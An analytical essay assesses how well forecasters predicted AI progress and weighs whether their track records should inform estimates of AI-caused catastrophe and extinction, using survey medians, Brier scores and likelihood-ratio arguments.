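Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly good, which is a little generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, before a correction to 72.6%. The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median answer given before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median answer given afterwards was about 10% above it.

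About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, which allows a rough check of calibration. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average across the survey's seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%.

Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. In April 2025 a group that included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. In July 2026 they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

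AI 2027 expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%, one of its largest misses. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Even so, the forecast they were grading was one of the most aggressive published, and on several measures it was more accurate than the LEAP medians.

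### Why some forecasts came closer than others

The difference in accuracy may be due to the horizon, since participants in the 2022 tournament were forecasting almost three years ahead, past the release of ChatGPT, and the AI Digest respondents only one year ahead. But a shorter horizon did not always make forecasts more accurate. The AI Digest respondents and the LEAP experts both forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, and the LEAP experts were further off, at 31% against 40%, although they answered about half a year later.

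Enthusiasm and an expectation of rapid progress do not seem to explain why the AI Digest respondents did better. Respondents who expected machines to match people at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. The choice of experts may also matter less than one would think, since LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts.

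The current scores shown with the questions may matter more. AI Digest eventually gave the current FrontierMath score as 24%, from OpenAI's own test of o3, while LEAP gave it as 19%, from Epoch AI's tests. Most of that gap came from differences in how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the test, since Epoch AI's result for o3 was also about 19%. The median forecast was 1.7 times the score shown in AI Digest's survey and 1.6 times in LEAP's. So the LEAP experts expected nearly the same proportional growth from a lower starting point, in half the time.

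Outdated starting figures also affected other questions. AI Digest gave the three companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but that figure was months old and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. LEAP told its panellists that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, and most of them expected 4% by the end of 2025. Todd gives the result as 5.7%, which makes the panellists look too cautious. But economists have since revised the starting figure to around 4.1%. If that is right, the share grew by about 40% in a year when the panellists expected it to double.

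The choice of benchmark affects whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate progress. SWE-bench Verified is the one test on which both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* were too optimistic. AI was already solving 72% of its problems, which left little room for improvement. Scores on FrontierMath, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro all started low, so progress on them could exceed expectations by a wide margin. Researchers keep writing new tests that current models fail, and organisers ask about those, which makes forecasters look more cautious than they would on a random selection of questions. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none.

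## Whether this record bears on estimates of catastrophe

AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters were further off than the experts. The experts also think AI is much more likely to cause human extinction than the superforecasters do. It takes further assumptions, most of them hard to defend, to conclude from this that the experts' catastrophe estimates are better or that the true risk is higher than either group believes.

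### What people have estimated

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked respondents one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They also asked everyone how likely the long-run result of human-level AI was to be "extremely bad", assuming that such AI will one day exist. The tournament's participants estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

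| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar from AI advances, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI, no date | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" result, assuming AI that can do every task | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
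| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |

The wording about control doubled the median, which is illogical because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The jump looks larger than it is because people answer in round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. For the undated question about AI advances, the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It was higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

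The tournament's medians are also imprecise. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median.

In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel answered a similar question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

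Some individual researchers give much higher figures. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people volunteered their numbers, so the numbers are a poor guide to what researchers in general think. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject was also self-selected, and its median answer was around 50% on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5%.

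### From a good record to a trustworthy estimate

The argument for using the record has three parts:

1. Accuracy on questions with known answers reflects skill and not just luck.
2. The skill carries over to events that are rare, distant and unprecedented.
3. So when two people disagree about catastrophe, the one with the better record deserves more trust.

The claim about skill is well supported in geopolitics, where the best forecasters in the IARPA tournament continued to do well, but less so in AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. As late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Success is also hard to interpret, because most of the errors underestimated the pace of progress. Someone who expected everything in AI to go fast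 would have scored well without being able to distinguish likely developments from unlikely ones.

Very little evidence supports the claim that forecasting skill carries over to estimates of catastrophe. IARPA's questions were short-range and left out very unlikely events. The dispute over extinction is about whether the right number is nearer 0.38% or 3%. If 3% is correct, a person who says 0.38% does worse than one who says 3% by an average of only (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0007 in Brier score per question, so it would take thousands of similar questions to detect the difference.

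To get around the missing outcomes, the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts for dates after 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports that people who did this well also gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, against 3% among all of them. But that fifth was five people. And the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to each other. People can predict their colleagues' views well without knowing what will happen in 2100.

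If both claims were true, the conclusion about trust would be reasonable, but it would still be unclear how much more trust a slightly better record deserves.

### The one direct test

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The more accurate forecasters gave risk estimates about as high as the less accurate ones did, with correlations that were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

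This result counts against any claim that the good forecasters are on one side, but it is weak evidence that accuracy and risk views are unrelated. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy. Individuals differ more than groups do, but with so few informative questions, much of the difference between individuals is luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk views would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that is statistically significant, so the test would fail to detect it roughly half the time.

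Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If the worried and the unworried expect much the same over the next few years, the results of those years can't show which group is right. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little risk of embarrassment. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if the worried participants thought that the dangerous systems were still some way off.

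Even a strong correlation between short-range accuracy and risk estimates would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about catastrophe, not whether their skill extends to predicting it.

### Why waiting settles little

Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each decade, and another gives it 1%. A decade passes without one. The first person had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result favours the second person's estimate by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 to 1. An observer who began undecided between the two estimates would now be about 52% confident in the second.

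Each further decade without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by 1.1. Reaching 20 to 1, which is still short of proof, would take about 32 such decades. This assumes that the decades are independent tests of the same risk, which is generous, because the AI of the 2050s is unlikely to resemble that of the 2030s.

The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are even harder to judge between. The experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then and the superforecasters 0.01%, so if none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1.

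High estimates for the near future are easier to test. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI misalignment would stop people going about life normally within a year at "maybe 20%", according to wennerberg. His estimate covers major wars and released bioweapons as well as extinction. A year without such disruption would favour someone who had said 1% by 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 to 1, and about fourteen such years would bring the ratio to 20 to 1. Williams's forecast of 70% within three years applies only if governments don't regulate AI. If they don't and the predicted outcome doesn't occur, the ratio against him would be 3.3 to 1.

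### Capability and catastrophe

A dated catastrophe estimate combines two judgments:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(dangerous capability by that date) × P(catastrophe, given that capability)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that dangerous AI will exist by some date, and a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the risk is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. If she underestimated the pace of progress, as most forecasters have, and the first figure should have been 90%, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. This is the strongest argument for using the record, because it corrects a kind of error that people have actually made and needs no assumption about general forecasting skill.

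After the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world as profoundly, arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once such AI exists, which benchmark scores don't measure.

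The correction also fails for many of the best-known estimates. The survey question about "extremely bad" results already assumes that the AI exists, so the answers don't include a probability of arrival that could be corrected. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the date researchers predicted for such AI moved much closer between the last two surveys. The mean answer fell from 14% to 9% between those two surveys. The correction also makes little difference to estimates with a distant end date. If someone already thinks the capability is 90% likely by 2100, raising that to 100% would only increase her estimate of catastrophe from 9% to 10%.

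A person can also underestimate capability while overestimating risk. If the correct numbers in the example were 0.9 and 0.02, the risk would be 1.8%, lower than her original 3% even though progress was much faster. Someone who expected disaster soon after AI reached a certain level, and then sees it pass that level without harm, has some reason to lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe given the capability.

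The two factors may not be independent. LEAP panellists, both optimistic and pessimistic, mostly agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If they are right, forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress will also underestimate the risk. The panel's median forecasts imply a limit to this effect, since the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

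### Risk forecasts that can be scored

A few resolved forecasting questions concern danger more directly than benchmark scores do. Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated how likely OpenAI was in 2025 to raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three levels, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

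Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology, even though three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This error is slightly relevant to estimates of catastrophe, because how people respond to a danger affects whether it does harm.

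The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk collected separate forecasts of AI's capabilities and their consequences. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but tests soon indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. By their own reasoning, the experts should then have multiplied their estimate by five. No outcome has tested the 1.5% estimate, and even ten years without such an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% as at 1.5%.

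The Forecasting Research Institute has put several more questions to the LEAP panel that will have answers within a few years:

- **Major harm.** The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it comes, comes by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031.
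- **Cybercrime.** Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts expect $25 billion in 2026 under slow AI progress and $31 billion under rapid progress.
- **Government restrictions.** The experts give a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because the models were already public.

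The harm question may also test the forecasts of a much more pessimistic group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, at least one such outcome would be about 85% likely. They are surely not independent, and some, such as inequality, build up gradually, so LEAP would not count them as events. Even so, it is unlikely that both groups are well calibrated.

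### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs a basis, such as an insurer's records of past car accidents or an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's path. They say extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgment, and nobody can check how good that judgment is when the probabilities are very low. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development that depend on these estimates, and to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

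O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary.

Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. He argued that a number states a belief more clearly than a word like "unlikely", and that giving one doesn't imply a formal model. Superforecasters have done well on elections and wars that also lacked a clear set of comparable past cases. This is a good answer to the claim that personal judgment carries no information, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about low probabilities well, because superforecasters earned their record on questions with much less extreme probabilities.

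Governments have to judge the risk, because even leaving AI alone makes sense only if the risk is low enough. But they may not need a precise figure. The tournament's superforecasters and experts gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of eight, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the major risks. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for human-level AI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on the odds. This works best for cheap precautions. A decision about whether to halt the development of a technology could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.4% or 50%.

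### Judging one person by his record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that AI built with anything like current methods will almost certainly kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's past predictions are a reason to give this estimate less weight. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small organisation to build smarter-than-human AI, probably by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single small project might get far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Recent progress has instead come from large companies using enormous amounts of computing power.

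Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he made the earliest predictions and has long since disowned them. They also argued that a fair record would include his warnings about advanced AI, which he was giving years before most researchers took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in days, as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate.

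His nanotechnology prediction deserves more attention than a wrong forecast about a benchmark would, because it was a forecast of catastrophe. If he gave extinction an 80% chance, for example, the outcome favours a forecaster who gave it 1% by about 5 to 1. But this is a single prediction about a different technology, and he made it when he was very young.

In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is considerably less pessimistic, gave about 8%. AI reached that level in time, which favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 on how fast AI would learn mathematics. But their disagreement about extinction is mainly over whether people will be able to control much more capable AI.
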